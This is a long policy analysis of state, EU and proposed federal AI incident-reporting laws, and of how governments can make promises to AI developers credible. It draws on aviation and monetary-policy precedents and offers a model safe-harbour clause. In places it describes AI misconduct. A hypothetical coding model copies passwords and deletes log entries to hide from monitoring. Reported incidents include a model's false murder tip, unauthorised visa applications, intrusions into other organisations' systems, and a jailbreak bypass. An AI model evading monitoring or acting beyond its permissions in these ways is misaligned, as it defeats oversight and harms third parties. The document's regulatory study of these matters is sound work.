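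New York's penalties were originally ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut them before the law took effect (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Technology companies had lobbied the governor for a weaker law, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In both New York and Europe, legislators changed published AI rules before companies had to obey them, mostly in the companies' favour. Developers cannot count on the next change favouring them too. New York's new office also has broad power to write rules and may add further reporting requirements.

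### One incident under three laws

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an engineer at a large developer notices missing entries in the company's logs. The company's coding model had copied some passwords and deleted the entries that would have shown this to the monitoring software. On 8 March the company's investigators conclude that the model did this to avoid being monitored. Nobody has been hurt, and the company was not testing the model for deception.

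The company must first decide whether the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Its lawyers could argue that the passwords opened nothing dangerous. Its safety staff might answer that a model that can hide a small theft could also hide preparations for a large one. None of the laws defines the phrase further, and a company that guesses wrong may have broken all three.

If the incident qualifies, the deadline depends on when the company knew enough. In Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March if the missing entries alone supported a reasonable belief, or by 11 March if only the investigators' conclusion did. The same dates apply in New York. The company could argue there that the 72 hours began with its formal determination on 8 March, but the second test makes that argument risky. In California, the report would be due on 16 or 23 March, depending on which day counts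 as the discovery.

A cautious company would report to all three states by 4 March, before it understood what had happened. Reporting early is safer because each state lets the company amend its report later. But vague thresholds and short deadlines produced many trivial reports in the SEC's municipal bond programme, and could do so here too.

The incidents that worried officials in 2026 are harder to fit into these definitions. On the published facts, Anthropic's false murder tip, visa applications and intrusions into other organisations' systems caused no deaths or injuries and nowhere near $1 billion in damage. They would count only if the models had deceived Anthropic in the way the fourth definition describes, which the company's accounts do not clearly show. California's law was already in force, but it probably did not require Anthropic to report any of them. Developers still have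 to decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

### Using a report against the firm that made it

In the example, the report would go directly to the Illinois attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under that state's law. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general. California sends reports to its emergency office, which cannot sue but may forward them to other state agencies.

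An incident does not itself violate these laws, but California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Illinois will from 2028. Suppose the framework in the example promised a daily check of the logs, and the incident report shows that nobody had done one for a month. The attorney general of California or New York could then seek up to $1 million for the broken commitment, using the company's own report as evidence.

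Each law also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a report could help an agency or an injured person bring a case under a different statute. Public-records exemptions keep journalists and competitors from obtaining the report through a records request, but a court could still order the company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit, because the exemptions are not a privilege like the one Colorado gave to environmental audits. New York does, however, preserve a large developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm.

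California and Illinois also expressly allow officials to send reports to the federal government, and New York allows its office to share them with other government bodies "at their discretion". Officials in California and Illinois must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while officials in New York may consider those risks but don't have to. A company's report could therefore reach the US Commerce Department, which can restrict a model and has made the company no promises. Reporting does not give an AI developer immunity from the state, and state immunity might not protect it from federal agencies anyway. In the 1990s, a Colorado firm could receive immunity from the state and still face enforcement by the EPA.

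Small state penalties may do little to overcome that fear. In the worked model, the developer stops reporting once it puts the chance of a $60 million sanction above 25 per cent. If three states each add a $1 million penalty for concealment, and the chance of detection stays at one in five, that threshold rises only to 26 per cent. The developer that distrusted a new agency, and put the chance of a sanction at 40 per cent, would still not report unless the extra penalties came to $45 million.

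Better protection for employees could achieve the same result. Officials are more likely to find a concealed fault if employees can safely call the attorney general. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against staff who work on these risks. When an employee in California asks a court to stop retaliation, the judge must consider the "chilling effect" on other employees. The law contains no similar instruction about the effect of enforcement on developers.

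The European maximum, 3 per cent of turnover, is much higher. A penalty of more than $225 million for concealment would persuade the developer in the model to report even if it were certain to face the $60 million sanction, and the Commission could impose that penalty on any company with a turnover above $7.5 billion. The threat would work only if the developer believed that the AI Office would find the concealed fault and impose something close to the maximum. The office has no record yet from which to judge either.

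### Why a duty to report does not make firms look

A developer can report only the faults it knows about, and in the worked model, fear of sanctions stops developers from searching for faults well before it stops them from reporting what they find. Higher penalties for failing to report do not encourage a developer to search, because a developer that has never found a fault has nothing to report. They make hiding a known fault riskier, which gives a developer that distrusts officials more reason to avoid finding out.

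California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't read its logs may never trigger it. The "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois closes part of this gap because a company can't delay by ignoring the obvious conclusion from facts it already has, but the deadline still doesn't start if nobody looks for those facts. Anthropic's false murder tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Even if the law had covered it, none of these deadlines would have started until an employee found it.

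All three states also require large developers to send officials a summary, usually every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. A developer can therefore reduce what it has to report by doing fewer assessments.

Legislators tried to counter this by requiring the published framework to describe how the developer identifies incidents and assesses risks. But each developer writes its own framework, and a state can penalise it for failing to follow what it wrote. A company that promises to search its logs daily therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate monitoring". The European rule is stronger in this respect because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks regardless of what they have written.

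Illinois goes further than the other two states. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted material. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on its findings. It must assess the company's internal controls, which could reveal that the company isn't following its framework. However, an audit checks whether a company met the law's requirements, and a company can easily comply with a vague framework.

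Under the definition of deception, a developer does not have to report a model's deception as a critical safety incident if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This is a useful protection for companies that look for deception, but it does not cover deception they find by chance while testing for something else.

### Federal efforts to displace the state laws

On 11 December 2025, before any of the three laws had taken effect, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. States with "onerous" laws could lose federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a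 federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

The order singles out laws that may "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution, so reporting duties were an obvious target. But a president cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had considered a moratorium on state AI laws without passing one. The law firm Morrison Foerster doubted the legal authority for many of the order's methods and advised developers to keep preparing for state reporting and audit requirements.

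Despite the order, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", as the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to those of the other two states, so developers do not have to meet three different tests.

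Each state also lets officials designate a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as its own, which developers can then meet instead. The Illinois General Assembly also required that the federal standard include independent audits. In New York, a developer that follows the federal standard must still send the state a copy of each report. The federal voluntary framework would be difficult to designate while it remains secret.

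California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer's testing agreement with CAISI forbade it to reveal certain findings, the developer might be excused from reporting them to California, but outsiders cannot tell whether any agreement contains such a term.

A developer deciding whether to report under these laws must therefore consider that a court or Congress might overturn them. If that happened, future reports would again be voluntary, but officials would keep the reports they already had.

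### Filings so far

There is no public count of reports made under the state laws. The first official figures are due from California, where the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing an annual summary, with developers' names removed, from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029.

The only public evidence on the quality of developers' submissions comes from Europe, where the AI Office reportedly found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient. Those documents concerned two sets of incidents and may have fallen outside the Act, so they are weak evidence of how companies respond when the law clearly compels them.

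California's first summary may contain very few incidents. The definition of an incident is narrow enough that a candid developer could go a whole year without having to report one, so a low number would not necessarily mean that developers are hiding accidents.

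## How a government can make its promise believable

The European and state AI laws specify what developers must report but give them few assurances in return. Officials in some earlier cases promised more. The table compares what they offered, who could undo it, and what firms did next.

| Case | What officials promised | Who could break or undercut it | What the firm could do | Disclosure or participation afterwards | Strength of the evidence |
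|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coors, 1993 | Nothing | Colorado's health department | Negotiate a settlement | Manufacturers nationwide audited more | Weak: a survey that relied on memory |
| State audit laws | Immunity from state penalties | The EPA | Ask Congress for protection | 25 organisations disclosed in Colorado | Weak: no before-and-after comparison |
| EPA Audit Policy | No punishment if the firm met nine conditions | The EPA, the Justice Department, private plaintiffs | Very little | Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed in 1997–2003 | Fairly good on inspections, weaker on leniency |
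| No Surprises | No demands for more land, water or money | The agencies, judges, Congress | Rely on a permit and a regulation | 14 plans by 1992, over 260 permits by 2000 | Moderate: other rules changed too |
| Thrift mergers | Goodwill would count as capital | Congress | Sue for damages | Nobody measured it | Good on compensation, none on disclosure |
| Alternating bank examiners | The same rules on a known schedule | Whichever examiners came next | Prepare for the stricter visit | About 3% more bad loans reported after federal visits | Good, but the reports were compulsory |
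| SEC initiatives, 2014 and 2018 | Fixed penalties or none | The SEC's commissioners | Point to the published terms | Most of the bond underwriting market and 97 advisers settled | Good on participation, no control group |
| Coinbase | A conversation | The SEC | Fight in court | Coinbase kept talking to the SEC | Weak: one firm |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No compulsory licensing under the June order | The Commerce Department | Negotiate | More access for Washington, less for AISI | Weak: several other causes |
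| EU Code of Practice | A year of good faith | The AI Office | Decline to sign | Two firms volunteered documents that officials found insufficient | Too early to judge |
| State AI laws | No release under public-records laws | Attorneys general, federal agencies | Use ordinary legal defences | No figures yet | None yet |

### Where the cases agree and differ

Firms reported their own violations in the largest numbers when officials had published what those firms would have to pay, kept to those terms, and had a fair chance of catching anyone who stayed silent. The SEC's two initiatives and the EPA's Audit Policy worked this way without giving firms a right they could enforce in court. A regulator with a record of keeping its promises can apparently be believed without a contract, at least for familiar violations and modest penalties.

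In several of these cases, one part of government undermined a promise that another had made. Congress undid the thrift regulators' agreements, and the EPA threatened firms that Colorado had forgiven. In June 2026, the officials who tested Anthropic's model and those who restricted it worked in different parts of the Commerce Department. A developer needs more than trust in the officials it deals with if those officials can't make commitments for the rest of the government.

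The EPA and the SEC promised to forgive past violations, whereas No Surprises and the thrift agreements promised firms how officials would treat them in future. A promise about the future is harder to keep because officials may learn that the old rules were dangerous. An AI developer that opens a model to testers would like both kinds of promise, but none of these cases tested them together. The thrifts had the strongest legal remedy, but nobody measured whether it changed what they told their regulators.

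### Fixed and published terms

Publishing the terms of a promise, as the SEC did in its two initiatives, gives officials more to lose by breaking it. In the earlier model, officials who break a promise lose the cooperation of every developer that learns of the breach, but developers cannot recognise a breach of terms they have never read.

Publishing the terms helps little when they are vague, as "material" was for bond issuers, or when officials can change them quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which left them about four weeks.

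Officials who cannot set a penalty in advance can still publish who will decide, on what evidence and how quickly. After the June shutdown, Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on jailbreaks, and offered its draft severity scale as a start. If officials adopted a scale, developers would know which findings might lead to a restriction, even if they did not know what the restriction would be.

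### Limits on how officials may use a disclosure

A government can promise not to use a report as evidence, or it can also promise not to use anything it finds by following up on the report. The narrower promise protects developers much less, because officials can still use the report to find other evidence. American criminal law has the same problem with witnesses whose testimony would incriminate them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed the government to compel such testimony if it used neither the testimony nor any evidence derived from it against the witness. Prosecutors who later charge such a witness must prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

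Facilities with immunity were more likely to report their own violations, which is some evidence that this limit works. It can fail because outsiders rarely know how an investigation began. A firm that expects to be caught may also rush to report so that officials can no longer use the facts, which is why the EPA excluded violations it would probably have found anyway. The limit doesn't protect a developer when someone else reports the fault, as Amazon did in June.

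### A recipient that cannot punish

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine American pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who has made a dangerous mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the investigation of a 1974 airline crash showed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information. On 30 April 1975 the FAA invited pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report hazards. Less than four months later, it agreed that NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, would receive the reports instead.

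The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the change was meant to keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. The system works as follows:

1. A pilot sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it on to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the accident investigators, with the name attached.
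3. Otherwise NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy.
4. NASA removes details that could identify anyone and analyses the rest. It sends urgent hazards to the FAA promptly, but only after removing those details.

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement under its general flight rules, except for crimes and accidents. But returning the strip that carries the pilot's name probably protects pilots better than the regulation does, because NASA no longer has the name to give to officials who want to break the promise. According to the FAA, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management as of 2021.

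Reporting also brings a benefit if the FAA hears of the mistake some other way. It may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

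The stamped strip proves the pilot met the deadline. AOPA says pilots often file reports to get this waiver, so the system does not depend on public spirit alone. The words "should have known" mean a pilot cannot extend the deadline by avoiding the facts. The waiver is weaker than the ban on using reports because it rests on an FAA policy that the agency says lacks the force of law.

According to Hoffmann (2010), Brazil, China, Spain and other countries had adopted versions of the system by 2010, and people working on medical and railway safety had adapted it. Its wide adoption does not show how effective it is, and even a large number of reports would not show how many mistakes pilots had left unreported.

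An AI version would have trouble keeping reports anonymous. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a useful description of a fault would often identify the model. A separate recipient would work best for weaknesses that many models share, such as a new jailbreak technique, because it could warn every developer without naming the one that reported it. For faults in a single model, officials would have to know whose model it was before they could act, so the developer would need legal protection as well as secrecy.

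The body that receives safety information from developers must also stay separate from the officials who can restrict their models. The US government's testing centre is part of the department that can impose such restrictions, and by autumn 2026 its staff were reportedly answering to the White House as well.

### A right to compensation

The thrifts' lawsuits show that a contract can make the government pay damages for breaking a promise, although one thrift waited almost 19 years for a court to settle the amount. By then the officials and legislators responsible had little reason to worry about it. The fixed daily payment suggested earlier would deter them more if the agency had to pay it promptly from its own budget.

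Unlike an agency's contract, a statute can authorise the payment and bind other agencies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that American agencies would need new legislation from Congress before they could require approval for AI models. The same legislation could also protect developers that disclose.

A later Congress could repeal the protection, as FIRREA overrode the thrift agreements. The original statute can reduce this risk by stating that the protection continues for anything disclosed before a repeal. If the later Congress removed that provision too, a developer that also held a contract would have a much better claim than one without.

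### Conditions on emergency orders

A regulator can promise to follow a procedure even in emergencies that no published rule covers. If officials must give reasons, other developers can tell whether a sanctioned rival broke a condition or officials broke a promise. Advance notice gives a developer a chance to correct a mistake or repair the fault before it loses its customers. A quick hearing lets someone other than the official who issued the order examine the evidence.

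If a restriction has an expiry date, officials must justify keeping it, and the developer does not have to get it removed. Similarly, when an American judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it or the other side agrees to an extension.

The June 2026 order was issued without an expiry date and lasted 18 days. Better procedure would have left developers with less to guess about, but a single case can't show that it would have led them to share more.

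Court review may achieve little if judges defer to officials on national security, or if the developer's lawyers cannot see the secret evidence. Officials can also keep renewing an order. But Mark and Scher warn that the usual process for making federal rules may be too slow for AI. Congress could address both problems by letting officials act first in a real emergency and requiring them to defend the decision within days.

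### Binding the rest of the government

An agency's promise gives a developer little protection if the agency must pass the developer's secrets to another agency that promised nothing. Congress can solve this at the federal level by making a protection apply to every federal agency, whatever legal power the agency uses. An agreement between agencies is easier to arrange, but a new administration can cancel it.

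The states are harder to bind. If Congress overrode their power to punish faults that developers disclose, it would also remove a safeguard against a federal regulator that did too little. Private plaintiffs and foreign governments could still act on anything they learned. A developer could still reasonably accept a promise from the federal government alone, because it was the federal government that took its competitor's model off the market in 2026.

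### The case for leaving officials free

The main objection to all these devices is that a safety authority must be free to act on the dangers it discovers. Governments test AI models because the models might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. If testers found such an ability and an earlier promise prevented officials from acting on it, the testing would have been worse than useless. Officials also know less about AI than the EPA knew about unlabelled chemical drums, so they are more likely to regret a rigid promise. Even the Center for American Progress, which condemned the administration's secretive approach, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let the president restrict models temporarily.

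Economists met the same conflict when they looked for ways to stop governments from creating surprise inflation. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed delegating the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In a simple version of the model, the banker tries to keep

w(y − k)² + i²

as small as possible. Here i is inflation and y is how far output stands above its normal level. The banker would like output to be k above normal, and w is the weight given to that goal. Output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected, but unforeseen shocks can also move it. Once people have learned what to expect, average inflation is wk, and the banker offsets a share w/(1 + w) of each shock.

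Suppose k is 4 per cent. A banker with a w of 1 produces average inflation of 4 per cent and offsets half of every shock. With a w of 0.25, average inflation falls to 1 per cent, but the banker offsets only a fifth of every shock. A banker who cared only about inflation would eliminate it but would not offset shocks at all. Rogoff showed that society does best with partial commitment, meaning a banker who is more averse to inflation than the public but still offsets part of each shock.

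*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) improves on this by letting the government overrule the strict banker but imposing a penalty when it does. The penalty should be high enough that the government leaves small shocks to the banker, and low enough that it would step in after a very large one. Because the banker knows this, the banker sets a policy the government will accept when a shock is extreme, so the government never has to overrule the banker. This arrangement is called an escape clause.

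A promise to AI developers could have an escape clause too. Suppose developers report 100 faults. For 90 of them, restricting the model would be worth $10 million to officials, mostly because it would calm the public. For another nine it would be worth $50 million, and for the one that is truly dangerous it would be worth $5 billion. The table shows what happens as officials have to give up more to restrict a model. It uses the earlier worked example, in which repair costs the developer $5 million, a sanction costs it $60 million and silence costs it $20 million on average.

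| What a restriction costs officials | Faults that lead to a restriction | Average cost of disclosing | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $65m | Stay silent |
| $20m | 10 | $11m | Disclose |
| $100m | 1 | $5.6m | Disclose |
| The law forbids restrictions | 0 | $5m | Disclose, but the dangerous model stays in use |

The escape clause does not have to be extremely narrow. Developers still disclose faults when officials can act on ten in 100, provided that acting is burdensome enough to deter officials from pursuing the 90 trivial ones. Officials might have to pay compensation, publish an explanation or risk losing in court.

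### Stopping a release without punishing the report

The table assumes that a developer cannot tell how serious its fault is. A developer that knows it has found the one dangerous fault also knows that officials will restrict the model. It therefore expects disclosure to cost $65 million and keeps quiet, so under the escape clause officials would not receive the most important report.

Officials can reduce this loss by separating the restriction from any penalty. Suppose $25 million of the $60 million sanction is revenue the developer loses while the model is offline, and the other $35 million is a fine. If officials stop the model but waive the fine, disclosure costs the developer $30 million. If being caught would cost it $100 million, the developer would report the fault if it thought officials had more than a 30 per cent chance of finding it, compared with more than 65 per cent if the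 fine remained. A developer may well put the chance of officials finding a dangerous fault in a widely used model between those two figures.

Waiving the fine would not persuade every developer, and the waiver should not cover one that knowingly released a dangerous model. But it adds little risk to the public, because the order has already stopped the model. The main drawback is that developers have less reason to be careful, and officials can limit this by refusing the waiver to repeat offenders, as the EPA did.

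In practice, a restriction can be a punishment. One test is whether officials would have restricted the model for as long, and on the same terms, if they had learned of the danger from an outsider rather than from the developer. They should also be willing to restrict a competitor's model that poses the same danger, and to lift the order once the developer has fixed the fault. An order that continues after the fault is fixed, or covers products without it, probably has another purpose.

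### The federal proposals of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Any of them would give developers a public statute in place of the secret voluntary framework. All three would keep testing and restriction in the same department, which is their main weakness on disclosure.

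The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed text. The July version requires public notice and comment for changes to its rules. It lets officials raise the computing-power and spending thresholds that bring a developer under the law, but not lower them. Each such change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to duties that arise later. A small developer could therefore predict fairly well whether the law would cover it.

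A large developer could predict much less. Under the bill, whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, and officials could easily disagree about both. The bill also counts "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident but does not define the phrase or, unlike the state laws, require death or injury. The phrase might have covered Anthropic's intrusions into other organisations' systems.

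Under a bill summarised by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would make the rules, receive the incident reports and license the private organisations that verify developers' safety work. These verifiers could in principle play NASA's role, but the bill gives them a strong reason not to. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended a fix, so a developer should expect its verifier to report everything.

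*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the July bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary order developers to suspend or restrict models, including those they use only internally. The bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, so more authorities could use what a developer discloses.

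An earlier draft went further. It would have let state attorneys general receive all the non-public information from its transparency and audit rules, and they would have shared enforcement with the federal attorney general. A June paper from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended this as a way to avoid making the federal government a single point of failure. That is a good argument if the danger is weak enforcement, but each extra enforcer also makes it harder to promise leniency.

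Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would have to disclose much of what they now volunteer. A licence could also serve as a useful promise if officials needed good reason to withdraw it. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because this determines the procedure officials must follow before taking it away. A developer that could lose its licence at any time because "circumstances change" would be no better protected than Anthropic was after June.

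The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Officials would depend less on what developers choose to report. But a developer that feared the evaluators could still avoid looking for faults, because they would see only the tests and records that exist. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Unless the final text limits the use of incident reports, a company that reported something like the false murder tip could give evidence to people who might sue it.

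The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and an emergency power limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which is close to a narrow escape clause. But the Commerce Secretary would get the power to halt models almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. For much of that time, officials could stop a model before they had published the standards it was supposed to meet, the situation Anthropic faced in June.

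*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. A developer can plan around a fixed wait, especially since it would apply whether or not anyone had disclosed a fault. The power to block training is much less predictable and would need the same conditions as any other emergency order.

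Anthropic's earlier proposals drew the opposite criticism. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Any limit on officials' discretion invites this criticism, which is sometimes right. A company that has suffered a sudden shutdown has an interest in making the next one difficult.

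New legislation could also leave the old powers untouched. If a bill required notice and review for its own emergency orders, but the Commerce Department could still send an is-informed letter, officials in a hurry would probably send the letter. The best answer comes from the Center for American Progress, which wants disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whatever legal authority officials use.

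### A model safe-harbour clause

A federal statute could combine these devices in a clause like this one:

1. **Who qualifies.** A developer qualifies if it gave the federal testing centre access to a model at least 30 days before release. It must also report any serious fault within 72 hours of the time it knew, or should have known, of the fault.
2. **Penalties.** No federal agency may penalise a qualifying developer on the basis of what it disclosed or of evidence derived from it. This does not protect deliberate violations or false statements.
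3. **Power to stop a model.** An agency may restrict the model, under any law, only if a Senate-confirmed official finds in writing that its use poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The official must also find that no narrower measure would remove the risk.
4. **Notice.** The agency must give the developer its reasons and evidence, with a summary of anything secret, and 24 hours to respond. It may act sooner if the harm would probably occur first.
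5. **Review and expiry.** A court must hear any challenge within three days. The order ends when the developer has repaired the fault, and after 14 days at the latest unless the court extends it.
6. **Compensation.** If a court finds that an order broke these rules, the agency must pay the developer $5 million from its own budget for each day of the restriction.
7. **Later changes.** A later amendment does not remove protection from anything already disclosed.

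Anthropic might not have qualified under the clause in June 2026, because nobody has shown that officials had access to Fable 5 for 30 days before its launch. But with the clause in place, the company would have known that it needed to give officials access by 10 May to qualify, and officials would have known that they were free to act if access began later.

If Anthropic did qualify, the second paragraph would have made no difference, because the information came from Amazon and officials did not fine the company. The third paragraph would have mattered most. On Anthropic's account, the bypass had exposed a few known vulnerabilities and one way to exploit a vulnerability, all of which weaker models could also have produced. With that evidence, an official could hardly have found an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Intelligence that a foreign military was about to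 obtain the model might have met the test, but the official would have had to put it in writing and show it to a judge.

The official would also have had to consider a narrower order than one that in effect shut out every user. For example, officials could have ordered the company to block the technique Amazon had found, as a new classifier later did. Officials worried about undiscovered bypasses might have found that insufficient, but they would have had to say so.

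On the Friday of the shutdown, officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models. The clause would have given it until Saturday afternoon, and a hearing by Monday 15 June if it challenged an order issued that Friday. The order would have expired on 26 June unless a judge extended it. On that date, the government actually restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations but kept Fable 5 offline for everyone. If a court had found the whole 18-day restriction unlawful, the Commerce Department would have owed $90 million, more than the $44 million needed to deter the short-serving officials in the earlier model. For an unlawful order that lasted only a week, it would have owed $35 million, and those officials might have thought the order was worth that much.

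The clause would not have helped OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later at the government's request. The clause would give officials a reason to rely more on such requests, and a developer that has agreed to one has no order to challenge. Congress could require officials to put requests in writing and publish them after a few months, so that other developers could at least see what the government had asked for and what happened to any company that refused.
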